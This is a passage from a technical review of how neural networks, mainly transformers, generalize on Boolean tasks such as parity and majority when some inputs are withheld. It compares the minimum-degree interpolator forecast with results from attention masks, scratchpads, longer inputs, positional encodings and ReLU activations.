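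Two-bit parity has a further weakness as a test. Suppose that +1 means "true" and −1 means "false". The logical AND of two bits is then +1 when both bits are +1 and −1 otherwise. On the three training inputs this is identical to parity, so AND is one of the interpolators. It is also the mixture with leakage exactly ½:

½(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + ½x₀x₁.

| Input (x₀, x₁) | Parity | Minimum-degree interpolator | AND |
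|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Both wrong rules give a negative answer on the withheld input, so both score 0%. A network with that score could be biased toward low-degree polynomials or toward a simple logical rule whose polynomial has the same degree as parity. The second explanation is worth considering because *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) describes a longer task on which transformers learned an AND of all the input bits instead of the minimum-degree interpolator.

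The squared error does distinguish the minimum-degree interpolator from AND. Over all inputs, it is 4 for the interpolator and 1 for AND, and the transformers that Ma and colleagues trained averaged 1.41. If the test inputs were uniform, these networks ended much closer to AND than to the interpolator, even though their 0% accuracy appeared to confirm the interpolator. They did not match AND exactly, since their average output of about −1.4 is below −1.

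Majority has the same ambiguity. The rule "x₂, or both x₀ and x₁" agrees with the majority on every training input. On the withheld inputs it outputs x₂, which has the same sign as the forecast in both cases. Its accuracy there is therefore 50%, but its error over all inputs is 0.5 instead of the forecast's 1. Like AND, this rule has half the target's coefficient on the highest-degree product. Both rules result from clipping the minimum-degree forecast to the range from −1 to +1. A network trained to choose between two classes could match the forecast's signs without reproducing its magnitudes.

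Cyclic triples and weighted pairs provide better evidence for low degree specifically, because an answer that is 8 too high, or has the sign of every term reversed, is hard to mistake for a familiar logical rule. The coefficient measurements also avoid this ambiguity, because the coefficient on x₀x₁ is ½ for AND and 0 for the minimum-degree interpolator.

### Rewarding symmetry restores most of the missing product

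A network might make the predicted error because it cannot represent the target function, or because training leads it to a different function that fits the training data equally well. Changing the training procedure or the architecture while keeping the data the same can distinguish these explanations.

The symmetry penalty from the previous section is one such change. By the same formula, the remaining error of 0.95 on cyclic triples corresponds to a leakage of about 0.66, so the network recovered roughly two thirds of the missing product. Its answers on the withheld inputs would then be about 2.8 too high instead of 8.

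Rotational symmetry determines the correct answer on all but one of the 4,096 withheld inputs. The target does not change when the circle of bits rotates, but the minimum-degree interpolator does, because it treats the first triple differently from the other fourteen. Any withheld input with at least one +1 can be turned into a training input by rotating that +1 into the first three positions. An interpolator that gives the same output for every rotation of an input must therefore be correct on the withheld input too. The exception is the input of all −1s, which every rotation leaves unchanged.

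The training data thus contained enough information for a learner that accounted for the rotations, but the standard transformer did not use it. Because the penalty also covered reorderings that change the target, some of the remaining error may come from a conflict between the penalty and the correct rule.

### An attention mask changes which function the network learns

Ma and colleagues changed the architecture instead. In a transformer, each position calculates how much weight to give every other position by comparing two learned vectors, a query and a key. The researchers added a mask M, a table with one number for each pair of positions, to this calculation:

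attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M)).

Here Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of each vector (not the number of input bits), and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The mask multiplies each weight by σ(M), which lies between 0 and 1, before the weights are rescaled. Training can adjust M, which the researchers initially set to +20 for the links that a task needs and −20 for the others. The unwanted links therefore start with about two billionths of the weight of the wanted ones.

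The researchers drew the masks by hand from the known rules. For parity, only the first two positions interact. For cyclic triples, the links follow the neighbouring triples. For weighted pairs, each attention head receives its own mask so that it can handle a different pair. For majority, the mask blocks links between different positions, because the researchers knew that the minimum-degree interpolator uses pairwise products and wanted to make those products harder to build.

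The masked transformers were almost perfect on three of the tasks. The next table compares them with the standard version and several controls, all on withheld inputs. For weighted pairs, it gives the squared error, so lower is better.

| Transformer | Parity accuracy | Majority accuracy | Cyclic accuracy | Weighted-pairs error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 60.1 ± 22.3% | 4.1 ± 5.1% | 14.98 ± 0.26 |
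| Random mask | 0% | 60.0 ± 22.4% | 0.9 ± 2.1% | not reported |
| All-zero mask | 0% | 70.3 ± 27.2% | 1.7 ± 2.4% | not reported |
| Pattern in starting weights, by matrix factorisation | 0% | 64.2 ± 20.7% | 59.1 ± 41.2% | 14.25 ± 1.10 |
| Pattern in starting weights, by gradient descent | 0% | 70.0 ± 27.4% | 0.2 ± 0.4% | 15.11 ± 0.41 |
| Correct mask, fixed | 80.0 ± 44.7% | 100% | 99.2% | not reported |
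| Correct mask, adjustable | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 5.44 ± 0.21 |

The random and all-zero masks have as many trainable parameters as the correct mask but contain no information about the task. They brought no consistent benefit, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. The fixed mask contains the correct pattern but is not trained. It worked almost as well, which suggests that the pattern caused the improvement.

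The two rows with the pattern in the starting weights test more directly whether an ordinary transformer can represent the pattern. These networks had no mask. Instead, the researchers chose the initial queries and keys so that the attention weights matched the intended pattern. For parity, the match at the start was as close as the mask's, so an ordinary transformer can represent this pattern. Training then moved the network away from it, and both versions ended at 0%. By the end, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) of the attention weights from their starting pattern was about 2.7, compared with 0.05 in the masked network. The exception is the factorisation method on cyclic triples, which averaged 59% with a very large spread, so a good starting point sometimes helped.

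The mask persists because its gradients are tiny. The gradient for each entry contains the factor σ(−M), which is about two billionths when M is +20. For a blocked link, the gradient also contains the attention weight, which is almost zero. The gradients for queries and keys are not kept small in this way.

The researchers also varied the strength of the mask. With starting values of +c and −c, a blocked link has e⁻ᶜ times the weight of an open one if the queries and keys favour neither link.

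| Starting values | Relative weight of a blocked link | Parity accuracy | Majority accuracy | Cyclic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.37 | 0% | 70.0 ± 27.4% | 20.4 ± 35.1% |
| ±5 | 0.007 | 0% | 89.9 ± 22.5% | 92.4 ± 14.0% |
| ±10 | 0.00005 | 59.0 ± 53.9% | 100% | 96.8 ± 1.7% |
| ±20 | 0.000000002 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

On parity, a mask that made the irrelevant links about 150 times weaker had no effect on accuracy. The network can cancel a weak mask by learning queries and keys whose scores offset it, but this becomes harder as the mask gets stronger. The bias toward the wrong answer was therefore strong as well as consistent, although leakage could have risen without changing accuracy as long as it stayed below ¾.

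It is less clear why the parity mask works. Limiting interaction to x₀ and x₁ does not rule out the function x₀ + x₁ − 1, which uses only those two bits. The mask may have the same effect as reducing the number of irrelevant bits, which weakens the preference for low degree in the random-feature model. Ma and colleagues do not test this explanation. Their gradient analysis explains why the mask survives, but not why the network learns the product rather than the sum.

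On weighted pairs, the mask also helped less than the drop in error from 14.98 to 5.44 suggests. A network that fitted the training half and answered 0 on every withheld input would have an error of 4.81, slightly lower than the masked network's. On the mixture line, the masked network's leakage would be 0.47, which puts its outputs close to zero. The mask removed most of the predicted sign reversal but did not teach the network the correct values.

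Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an "oracle assumption" that whoever designs the mask already knows which bits belong together. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can reach the correct function from the same incomplete data when someone supplies part of the answer, but they do not provide a way to discover an unknown rule.

The same paper also tests addition and multiplication of three-digit numbers, but it describes these tests as in-distribution, meaning that training and test pairs come from the same population. The researchers listed all one million pairs of numbers, trained on a small fraction and tested on the rest. With 0.4% of the pairs for training, the standard transformer got 1.0% of the sums right and the masked one 60.4%. For multiplication, with 3% of the pairs, the figures were 6.5% and 77.5%. These tests measure how many examples a network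 needs. They do not withhold any particular digit or position, so the minimum-degree interpolator gives no distinct error to check for.

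## Parity and majority on longer inputs

Networks often fail on test problems longer than those they were trained on, and parity is a standard example. When the input has a fixed number of bits, this failure is another case of a gap in the training data. The length of an input is then w, the number of its bits that equal −1. Training covers the inputs with w ≤ r, and those with w > r are withheld.

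Counting the −1s makes sense for parity because each −1 flips the answer and multiplying by +1 leaves it unchanged. A 15-bit input with three −1s is therefore in effect a three-step problem.

Length can also mean the number of input positions, as when a network trains on 20 bits and is tested on 40. The new positions do not exist in training, so a polynomial in the training bits cannot describe them (the same problem arises with longer numbers in arithmetic). One solution is to fill the missing positions with +1 during training. These positions are then frozen bits, and the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on them. It computes the parity of the old positions only, which is correct on half of the full-width inputs. Limiting the number of −1s leads to a very different prediction.

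### The lowest-degree fit to short inputs

Abbe and colleagues prove that, whatever the target, exactly one interpolator has degree r or less. The proof that one exists starts from the gap. Any r + 1 bits of a training input include at least one +1, so

(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) … (xᵣ₊₁ − 1) = 0,

and the same equation holds for every other choice of r + 1 bits. As in the Background, the equation gives a lower-degree replacement for the product of those bits, and repeated replacement removes every term above degree r.

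A counting argument shows that the polynomial is unique. There are C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, r) products of at most r bits, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. There are as many inputs with at most r entries equal to −1. A polynomial of degree r or less therefore has one coefficient for each training input. Since such a polynomial can fit any set of training outputs, the equations for its coefficients have only one solution. The minimum-degree interpolator cannot have a degree above r, so it must be this polynomial.

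For the parity of k bits, the polynomial has a simple form. Write each bit as 1 + (xⱼ − 1) and multiply out. The result is a sum over all subsets of the bits, in which each subset contributes the product of its factors (xⱼ − 1). A factor is 0 if the bit is +1 and −2 if it is −1, so a subset of i bits contributes (−2)ⁱ if all its bits are −1 and nothing otherwise. An input with w −1s has C(w, i) such subsets. The minimum-degree interpolator keeps the subsets of up to r bits:

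Pᵣ(w) = 1 − 2w + 4C(w, 2) − 8C(w, 3) + … + (−2)ʳC(w, r).

The terms the formula leaves out are zero on every training input. For two-bit parity with r = 1, the formula is 1 − 2w, which gives −3 at w = 2. If the target ignores some bits, w counts only the −1s among the relevant bits.

Abbe and colleagues also prove that the interpolator's mean squared error over all inputs is greater than C(k − 1, r)². For 15-bit parity with r = 6, this bound is 3,003² = 9,018,009. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. The bound includes only the constant term of the interpolator, and adding the other coefficients gives an exact error of 74,990,918.

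### Parity: one answer for every longer input

The theorem concerns the average error. The forecast at each length, derived for this report, follows from the formula. Pᵣ is a polynomial of degree r in w, and it alternates between +1 and −1 at w = 0, 1, 2, …, r, starting at +1. It therefore changes sign r times over that range. Since a polynomial of degree r has at most r zeros, Pᵣ has none beyond w = r, so on every longer input the forecast keeps the sign it had at w = r, which is (−1)ʳ.

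A network that behaved as forecast would give the same answer to every input longer than its training inputs. The correct answer alternates with length, so the network would be wrong at length r + 1, right at r + 2, wrong at r + 3 and so on. The table shows the case r = 6.

| Number of −1s | Correct answer | Forecast | Correct sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (in training) | +1 | +1 | yes |
| 7 | −1 | 127 | no |
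| 8 | +1 | 769 | yes |
| 9 | −1 | 2,815 | no |
| 10 | +1 | 7,937 | yes |
| 15 | −1 | 242,815 | no |

At w = 7, the only missing term is (−2)⁷ = −128. Leaving it out raises the answer from −1 to 127.

The forecast's sign is correct either 0% or 100% of the time at any single length, but its average accuracy over all withheld 15-bit inputs is 43%, which looks like guessing.

Leakage would have to be almost complete to correct the sign. A mixture with weight α on the true parity outputs 127 − 128α at w = 7, which is negative only when α is above 127/128. For general r, α must exceed 1 − 1/2ʳ⁺¹ to correct the sign at the first withheld length. With r = 1, this threshold is the ¾ found earlier for two-bit parity.

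When a network chooses between "even" and "odd", its answer can be compared only with the sign of the forecast. A much simpler rule, repeating the answer for the longest training inputs, gives the same sign. Alternating accuracy would therefore be consistent with minimum-degree bias, but the simpler rule could also explain it.

### Majority: more training lengths can make the forecast worse

Majority separates the two rules. The majority of seven bits is +1 when at most three bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. If training includes up to four −1s, the minimum-degree interpolator is

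1 − 2C(w, 4).

It equals −9, −29 and −69 at lengths five, six and seven, so its sign is correct at all of them. If training also includes length five, the polynomial needs another term to fit the new examples:

1 − 2C(w, 4) + 8C(w, 5).

This equals 19 at length six and 99 at length seven, where the correct answer is −1. The extra training data made a previously correct forecast wrong.

The polynomial's shape explains this. It falls from +1 at w = 3 to −1 at w = 4 and must also equal −1 at w = 5, so it turns around between 4 and 5 and is rising when it leaves the training range. Including length six reverses the direction again.

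| Longest training inputs | Forecast at w = 4 | w = 5 | w = 6 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three −1s | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| four −1s | in training | −9 | −29 | −69 |
| five −1s | in training | in training | 19 | 99 |
| six −1s | in training | in training | in training | −41 |

In the top row every training answer is +1, so a constant fits the data and the forecast is wrong at all longer lengths. These majority forecasts were also derived for this report; Abbe and colleagues tested longer inputs only on parity. The row for five −1s would be the most informative to test, because a network that repeated its last training answer would be right at lengths six and seven, while a network with minimum-degree bias would be wrong at both.

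### The 15-bit parity experiment

The researchers trained multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers, not transformers, to compute the product of all 15 input bits. They trained separate networks on inputs with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 bits equal to −1, and on the full set, then computed each network's degree profile. Networks trained with a lower limit on the number of −1s had a smaller coefficient on the 15-bit product and more mass at low degrees.

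This is the direction we would expect from the length theorem. The target depends on every bit, so the random-feature theorem does not cover this result either. The result does not test the constant-sign forecast, because the researchers published degree profiles but not the error at each length.

Abbe and colleagues also used the theorem to design a training method. A network trained on inputs with at most r bits set to −1 should learn terms of at most r bits, so raising the limit in stages should let it build high-degree terms from lower-degree ones. For 16-bit parity they raised the limit from 4 to 8, 12 and 16, and for 30-bit parity they raised it by one at a time. Each stage ended when the training loss fell below 0.001. The staged networks needed fewer examples than networks trained on all inputs at once. On 30 bits, ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples. The last stage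 includes inputs with any number of −1s, so the method speeds up learning but does not produce extrapolation.

### Accuracy at each length in language models

The most direct evidence on accuracy at individual lengths comes from pretrained language models. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four LaMDA models, which are Google transformers with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. The models read strings of 0s and 1s and answered whether the number of 1s was even or odd, so a 1 here corresponds to −1.

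One experiment varied the number of bits. The models trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits according to the main text, or 3 to 20 according to the appendix, and were tested on strings of up to 40. Models of all four sizes failed in the same way outside the training range, and the larger ones did little better. Longer random strings usually contain more 1s, so this experiment varied the number of 1s as well as the number of bits.

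The researchers separated them by fixing the width at 30 bits. Training strings had 10 to 20 ones, and test strings had 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range. Outside it, accuracy averaged close to chance but swung periodically between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of ones changed, so the models were not guessing at each count. This pattern occurs when a model gives the same answer over a run of counts while the correct answer alternates.

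The minimum-degree forecast for this experiment needs a small change because the training data leave out both low and high counts. The target depends only on the number of 1s, and the interpolator is unique, so it must also depend only on that number. Fitting the eleven training counts takes a polynomial of degree ten. The polynomial changes sign ten times between 10 and 20, so all its zeros lie in that range, and it equals +1 at both ends. The forecast is therefore "even" for every count below 10 or above 20, and accuracy there should be 100% at even counts and 0% at odd counts.

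Anil and colleagues attribute the swings to a tendency to answer 0 or 1 depending on whether the string contains many more 0s or many more 1s. If they are right, the answers should be opposite on the two sides of the training range, and the forecast gives the right constant on only one side. The measurements support the alternating pattern but don't show that minimum degree causes it.

Changing the training range slightly would help decide between the explanations. If the training inputs had 11 to 19 ones, the minimum-degree forecast would become "odd" on both sides, whereas a model that responds to the more common symbol should hardly be affected.

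Pretraining complicates the comparison with small networks, although the researchers report that, in initial experiments, networks trained from scratch often reached similar accuracy inside and outside the training range. Networks with the same architecture, data and training-range loss also differed widely on unfamiliar lengths when only the learning rate or batch size changed. Larger learning rates gave the best results, which fits the earlier finding that they increase leakage.

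### Counting instead of stepping

Anil and colleagues conclude that the models count all the 1s at once and convert the count into an answer, instead of going through the bits in order. The data sets support this. There are about a billion 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones, and the data set contained one million strings in total, yet the models answered new strings perfectly when the count was familiar. They failed on unfamiliar counts, which is consistent with learning a separate rule for each count, since such a rule gives no information about the next one.

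The 2022 paper *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also suggests that the transformer in its own parity experiments counts 1s and fails at counts that were rare in training. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) found that transformers with standard training generalized somewhat to longer strings but not to strings with more 1s than they had seen. For parity, the number of 1s therefore seems to matter more than the length of the string.

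Counting is compatible with minimum-degree bias, because the minimum-degree interpolator for parity is a function of the count. But the interpolator gives a definite value for every input, while a learned conversion from counts to answers could give any answer for counts outside the range it learned from.

A lack of capacity cannot explain the failure at a width of 30 bits, because a table listing the answer for each of the 31 possible counts of ones would solve the task. For inputs of unlimited width, capacity depends on numerical precision. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) constructs a single three-layer transformer that gives the correct parity at every input length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that the accuracy of fixed-precision transformers without intermediate steps approaches 50% on random inputs as the inputs grow. This limit disappears if the precision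 grows with the logarithm of the input length. Both results concern the functions that a transformer can compute with some choice of weights, and neither shows which function training will find.

Parity is still used as a test. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses it because the rule is simple but hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs. The paper trains a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and tests it on 128-bit strings.

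### Writing out the running parity

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For parity, Anil and colleagues had the model write the parity of the bits read so far. For the string 11011011, the scratchpad is 10010010, and its last digit is the answer. In the ±1 notation, each step multiplies two values:

new parity = old parity × next bit.

Without a scratchpad, the training data give only the final product of many bits, and a polynomial of lower degree can fit the short examples equally well. A scratchpad adds the correct answer for every step, and each step depends on two values that have only four combinations. All four occur in training once some inputs contain two −1s, so the only interpolator for the step is the correct rule. An input with thirty −1s uses the same four combinations as an input with two. If no training input had more than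 one −1, the combination (−1, −1) would be missing, and the forecast for that step would again be −3.

The argument assumes that the network uses the right two values at each step, but the fine-tuned models did not. They failed on longer strings with a scratchpad much as they had without one. Anil and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar positions or a tendency to stop too early could explain this. They padded the strings and scratchpads so that the total length stayed the same and each bit was at a familiar distance from its step. Padding improved accuracy, but the models still failed on longer strings. They made mistakes even in the early steps, at step numbers covered in training.

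The researchers then hid the symbols that the correct rule did not need. Hiding them in both the string and the scratchpad gave perfect accuracy on longer inputs. Leaving them visible only in the string reduced accuracy more than leaving them visible only in the scratchpad. The two-value rule thus extended to longer inputs as expected, and the difficulty was finding the two values. Someone who knew the rule had to supply that step, as with the attention masks that Ma and colleagues designed by hand.

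Prompting gave better results than fine-tuning with a scratchpad alone. The researchers rewrote parity as a story in which named people take turns flipping a coin or leaving it alone, with each step numbered. They gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few short worked examples without further training, and it could track the coin through up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt improved the results further. These experiments do not test the minimum-degree forecast, because the forecast requires knowing which inputs the training data leave out, and nobody specified that for LaMDA's pretraining text.

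### Formats that make each step easier to find

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, addressed the search problem with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model repeatedly applies one rule to turn the previous state into the next. For parity, each state contains a pointer to the current position, the bit at that position and the running parity, which keeps the values the model needs close together. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, the model could solve strings of 50 to 55 bits. Abbe and colleagues put the gain in the earlier work by Anil and colleagues at roughly 10 bits.

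The improvement is large but limited, which fits the division of the task into a rule and a search. With this format, training no longer omits any bit values that the multiplication rule needs, but the model must still locate bits at positions beyond those it used in training.

The same researchers propose a measure of difficulty, the "globality degree", that helps to explain both the counting strategy and the benefit of steps. It is the smallest number of input symbols that a model must examine, in addition to the count of each symbol, to learn something useful about the answer. The parity of a whole string has a globality degree of zero, because the count of 1s already determines it. This agrees with the finding that models learn whole-string parity by counting, even though the function has the highest possible polynomial degree. The parity of a large hidden subset of the bits has a higher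 globality degree, because the overall count gives little information about the subset. Written steps help by reducing the problem to a few symbols at a time.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows why a model trained only on final answers is slow to find the subset of bits that determines the parity. On random inputs, the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so an almost correct guess at the subset predicts the answer no better than chance. The useful part of the average gradient is therefore exponentially small, and a little noise hides it. Training on intermediate steps provides the guidance that final answers lack.

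*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve whole-string parity through such steps. Its other method uses a simpler skill, checking whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal. The model repeats this check, appending each result to the string. Each step again compares two values, which is a degree-2 function.

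Success with written steps does not always mean success on longer inputs. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), transformers saw worked examples of the parity of a secret set of bits and had to apply the same rule to a new input. With written steps, they generalised to secret sets that had never appeared in training. For sets of three bits chosen from D positions, the number of training sets they needed grew in proportion to D log D, while the number of possible sets grows with the cube of D. The inputs stayed the same length, so this is evidence of generalisation to new combinations of familiar steps, not to longer inputs. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) studies how changes in the data can harm parity models that use written steps (chain of thought, or CoT), which is another reason not to expect the steps to fix every failure to generalise.

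Intermediate supervision can also be applied inside the network. Shaw and colleagues wrote a parity program in which each position combines its own bit with the parity from the position to its left. The answer moves one position per layer, so a string of N bits takes N − 1 passes through the same layer. They translated the program into transformer weights, showing that the architecture can run it, and also trained transformers on the program's intermediate values. Across their tasks, this supervision was sometimes enough for a network to learn the intended algorithm and sometimes not. One cause of the failures was the way the network represented positions.

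## Conditions under which the forecast weakens

The way a network represents positions can change what it learns from fixed-length inputs as well as from longer ones. Along with the number of irrelevant bits, the architecture and the learning rate, it affects the leakage, which is the weight α that the learned function places on the true target. None of these choices changes the gap or the minimum-degree forecast. Most of the measurements come from small parity tasks in the 2024 article by Abbe and colleagues.

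### Few or no irrelevant bits

The theorem for random-feature models guarantees the minimum-degree interpolator only as the ambient dimension grows without limit. To see what happens at small dimensions, Abbe and colleagues embedded two tasks in inputs of various sizes. One was two-bit parity without the pattern (−1, −1). The other was the four-bit parity x₀x₁x₂x₃ with x₀ frozen at +1. The forecast for the second task is x₁x₂x₃, and a network with leakage α learns

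(1 − α)x₁x₂x₃ + αx₀x₁x₂x₃.

On two-bit parity, the transformer had a strong low-degree bias even when the input had few bits. The random-feature model gave more weight to higher-degree terms with short inputs, and less as the number of irrelevant bits grew, as the theorem suggests.

On four-bit parity, contrary to the forecast, the transformer almost recovered the true function, x₀x₁x₂x₃, when the input contained only the four relevant bits, even though x₀ never changed during training. With a few irrelevant bits added, the coefficient of x₀x₁x₂x₃ fell rapidly and the transformer learned x₁x₂x₃, as forecast.

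A weaker preference for low degree cannot fully explain the recovery. In the rough penalty calculation from the Background, the product of four bits has penalty α²d⁴ and the product of three has (1 − α)²d³. The total is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1), which is only 0.2 for d = 4. Something must favour the target for α to get close to 1.

One possible explanation is that the network favours functions that treat all positions alike. With no irrelevant bits, four-bit parity depends only on the number of −1s, whereas x₁x₂x₃ ignores one position. In two-bit parity, the target and the forecast x₀ + x₁ − 1 both treat the two bits alike, so this preference would favour neither. That would account for both results, but Abbe and colleagues did not test it. A simple test would be to train on every four-bit input except (−1, −1, −1, −1). The minimum-degree interpolator then treats all four bits alike and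 gives −15 on the missing input, where the correct answer is +1. If the explanation is right, the low-degree bias should return even without irrelevant bits.

The two-bit result is also evidence against the idea that the parity mask of Ma and colleagues worked by removing the influence of the irrelevant bits. The transformers that Abbe and colleagues trained kept their bias even when there were few such bits. This evidence is indirect because the two groups used different networks and learning rates.

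The four-bit result matters for tasks in which every input affects the answer, such as the parity of a whole string or the sum of two numbers. Most of the experiments that support the forecast embedded a small rule in a larger input, so they included irrelevant inputs that these tasks lack. The forecast can still hold without irrelevant inputs. All the bits matter in the pointer tasks and in cyclic triples, and the transformers' errors on those tasks were close to the predicted values. Abbe and colleagues point out that in cyclic triples the degree and the gap are small compared with the input. In the four-bit task, the degree equals the number of bits. They regard such results, including the one for the AND task in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn*, as "boundary cases".

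When the target depends on every input bit, a network can also fail to fit its training data. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that this happened to small transformers trained on parity. The forecast does not apply to such a network, because the network has not learned any interpolator.

### Causal attention and positional embeddings

The transformers in the main experiments used bidirectional attention, in which every position receives information from every other, and positional embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each bit's position. With a causal mask, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in language models that generate text from left to right.

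A causal transformer without positional embeddings can still tell the order of the bits because each position has a different set of predecessors, whereas a bidirectional one cannot. Earlier research had found that such causal models sometimes generalized better to longer inputs, so Abbe and colleagues tried this design on their own tasks.

The target was the product of two bits in a 16-bit input, with one of the two frozen at +1 during training. The researchers varied the positions of the two bits and trained ten networks for each placement. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the leakage. The last column gives the output on withheld inputs implied by the leakage in the third column.

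| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage without positional embeddings | Leakage with positional embeddings | Output on withheld inputs, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | −0.10x₁ |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04x₀ |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.88x₁₅ |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.06x₁₄ |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.70x₈ |
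| x₂x₈ | x₈ | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00x₂ |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₇ | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.98x₁₃ |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₁₃ | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.96x₇ |

To derive the last column, call the frozen bit xᵢ and the other bit xⱼ. The learned function is (1 − α)xⱼ + αxᵢxⱼ. On a withheld input xᵢ is −1, so the output is

(1 − α)xⱼ − αxⱼ = (1 − 2α)xⱼ.

The correct answer is −xⱼ. At α = 0 the output is xⱼ, which has the right magnitude but the wrong sign. At α = ½ the output is zero. The networks with the two large leakage values produced outputs close to zero on withheld inputs, so those values do not show that the networks learned the product or made a confident error.

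For a network with leakage α, the squared error on withheld inputs is 4(1 − α)². This equals 4 for the minimum-degree interpolator, about 0.8 at α = 0.55 and about 1.1 at α = 0.47. A network that fitted the training half and answered 0 everywhere else would have an error of 1. Accuracy would be misleading here because the output changes sign at α = ½. It would be 0% at α = 0.47 and 100% at α = 0.55, although the outputs differ by only 0.16.

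The two large leakage values, 0.55 and 0.47, both occurred when the frozen bit was the first or last in the input and its partner was next to it. Freezing the partner instead brought the leakage close to zero. Eight placements are too few to establish a rule, and Abbe and colleagues do not identify the cause. Restoring the positional embeddings reduced the two values to 0.17 and 0.01, so the causal mask alone does not remove the bias. With both bidirectional attention and positional embeddings, leakage was negligible for every placement.

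Other evidence on position encoding comes from tests on longer inputs, which do not measure leakage. Altabaa and colleagues found that how positions were encoded strongly affected whether small transformers could handle longer inputs, and that different tasks needed different methods. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) examines a task that requires only selecting the right position. The learned rule carried over exactly to longer inputs with rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two positions. With absolute encodings, which represent each position separately, it remained tied to the training range.

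Abbe and colleagues used absolute positional embeddings. They considered relative ones unsuitable because neighbouring bits in their tasks have no special relationship. Their results therefore do not show how far a transformer with rotary encodings would depart from the minimum-degree solution.

### Perceptrons, mean-field networks and learning rates

Abbe and colleagues trained two other architectures on two-bit parity, cyclic triples and weighted pairs: an MLP with four hidden layers and a mean-field network. The mean-field network has two layers and averages the contributions of its 65,536 hidden units. Unlike in a random-feature model, both layers are trained, so the network can learn which input bits matter.

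The MLP and the mean-field network learned a mixture of the forecast and the target on all three tasks, with more leakage than the transformer. The order was similar for the majority of three bits in a 40-bit input. The random-feature model learned the minimum-degree interpolator, the transformer leaked a little, and the MLP and the mean-field network leaked considerably more. None of the four models recovered the target, even though the target, unlike the forecast, treats the three relevant bits alike.

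When Abbe and colleagues increased the input for two-bit parity from 15 to 40 bits, and so the number of irrelevant bits from 13 to 38, leakage fell in the random-feature model but stayed about the same in the transformer, the MLP and the mean-field network, which train all their layers. A network that has learned to ignore the irrelevant bits should be unaffected by having more of them, whereas the fixed first layer of a random-feature model always mixes them in. In transformers, the number of irrelevant bits did matter on four-bit parity when there were very few.

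The 40-bit runs also relaxed the condition that training include every input outside the gap. There were too many to list, so the researchers drew 32,768 at random, about four in every hundred million. This was enough because the rule depends on only two or three bits, and the sample contains every permitted combination of them thousands of times.

Leakage in MLPs also depends on the task. An MLP with the same layer sizes matched the influence of the frozen bit to within 10% on the larger pointer tasks, so any leakage there was small. It leaked most visibly on tasks with gaps that involve two or three bits. No experiment compares a frozen bit with a missing pattern while keeping the target and training settings the same, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

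Abbe and colleagues trained the MLP on two-bit parity in a 15-bit input at a range of learning rates. Larger rates produced more leakage (α), but it stayed below 0.5, and the network could not be trained at rates above 0.2. The output on (−1, −1) is −3 + 4α, so larger rates moved it closer to the correct answer of +1, but it remained below −1 at every rate that worked.

These measurements do not cover transformers, but the learning rates in the two transformer studies differ in the direction the MLP result would suggest. Pushkin and colleagues report that the earlier transformers reached the minimum-degree interpolator on binary inputs with a learning rate of 0.00001. Ma and colleagues, whose parity networks appeared to leak more, started at 0.001, a hundred times higher, and lowered the rate to 0.0001 during training. Their transformers also had four layers instead of twelve, so the learning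 rate is not the only possible cause.

### The odd-even exception for ReLU

The choice of activation function can cancel the preference for low degree at particular degrees. Abbe and colleagues show this for random-feature models with ReLU, which can be written as

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

For each unit, z is a weighted sum of the input bits plus a random constant b (the bias) with the same typical size as the weights. The linear part, ½z, contributes only single bits and a constant. The other part, ½|z|, does not change when every term of z changes sign, so it contains only products with an even number of factors, one of which can be b. A product of three bits therefore comes from a four-factor term that includes b, and it is as weak in each unit as a product of four bits.

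The table shows how the squared norm of the output weights must grow with d for the model to build a term of fixed size.

| Degree of the term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (1 + z)⁶ | d | d² | d³ | d⁴ | d⁵ | d⁶ |
| ReLU | d | d² | d⁴ | d⁴ | d⁶ | d⁶ |

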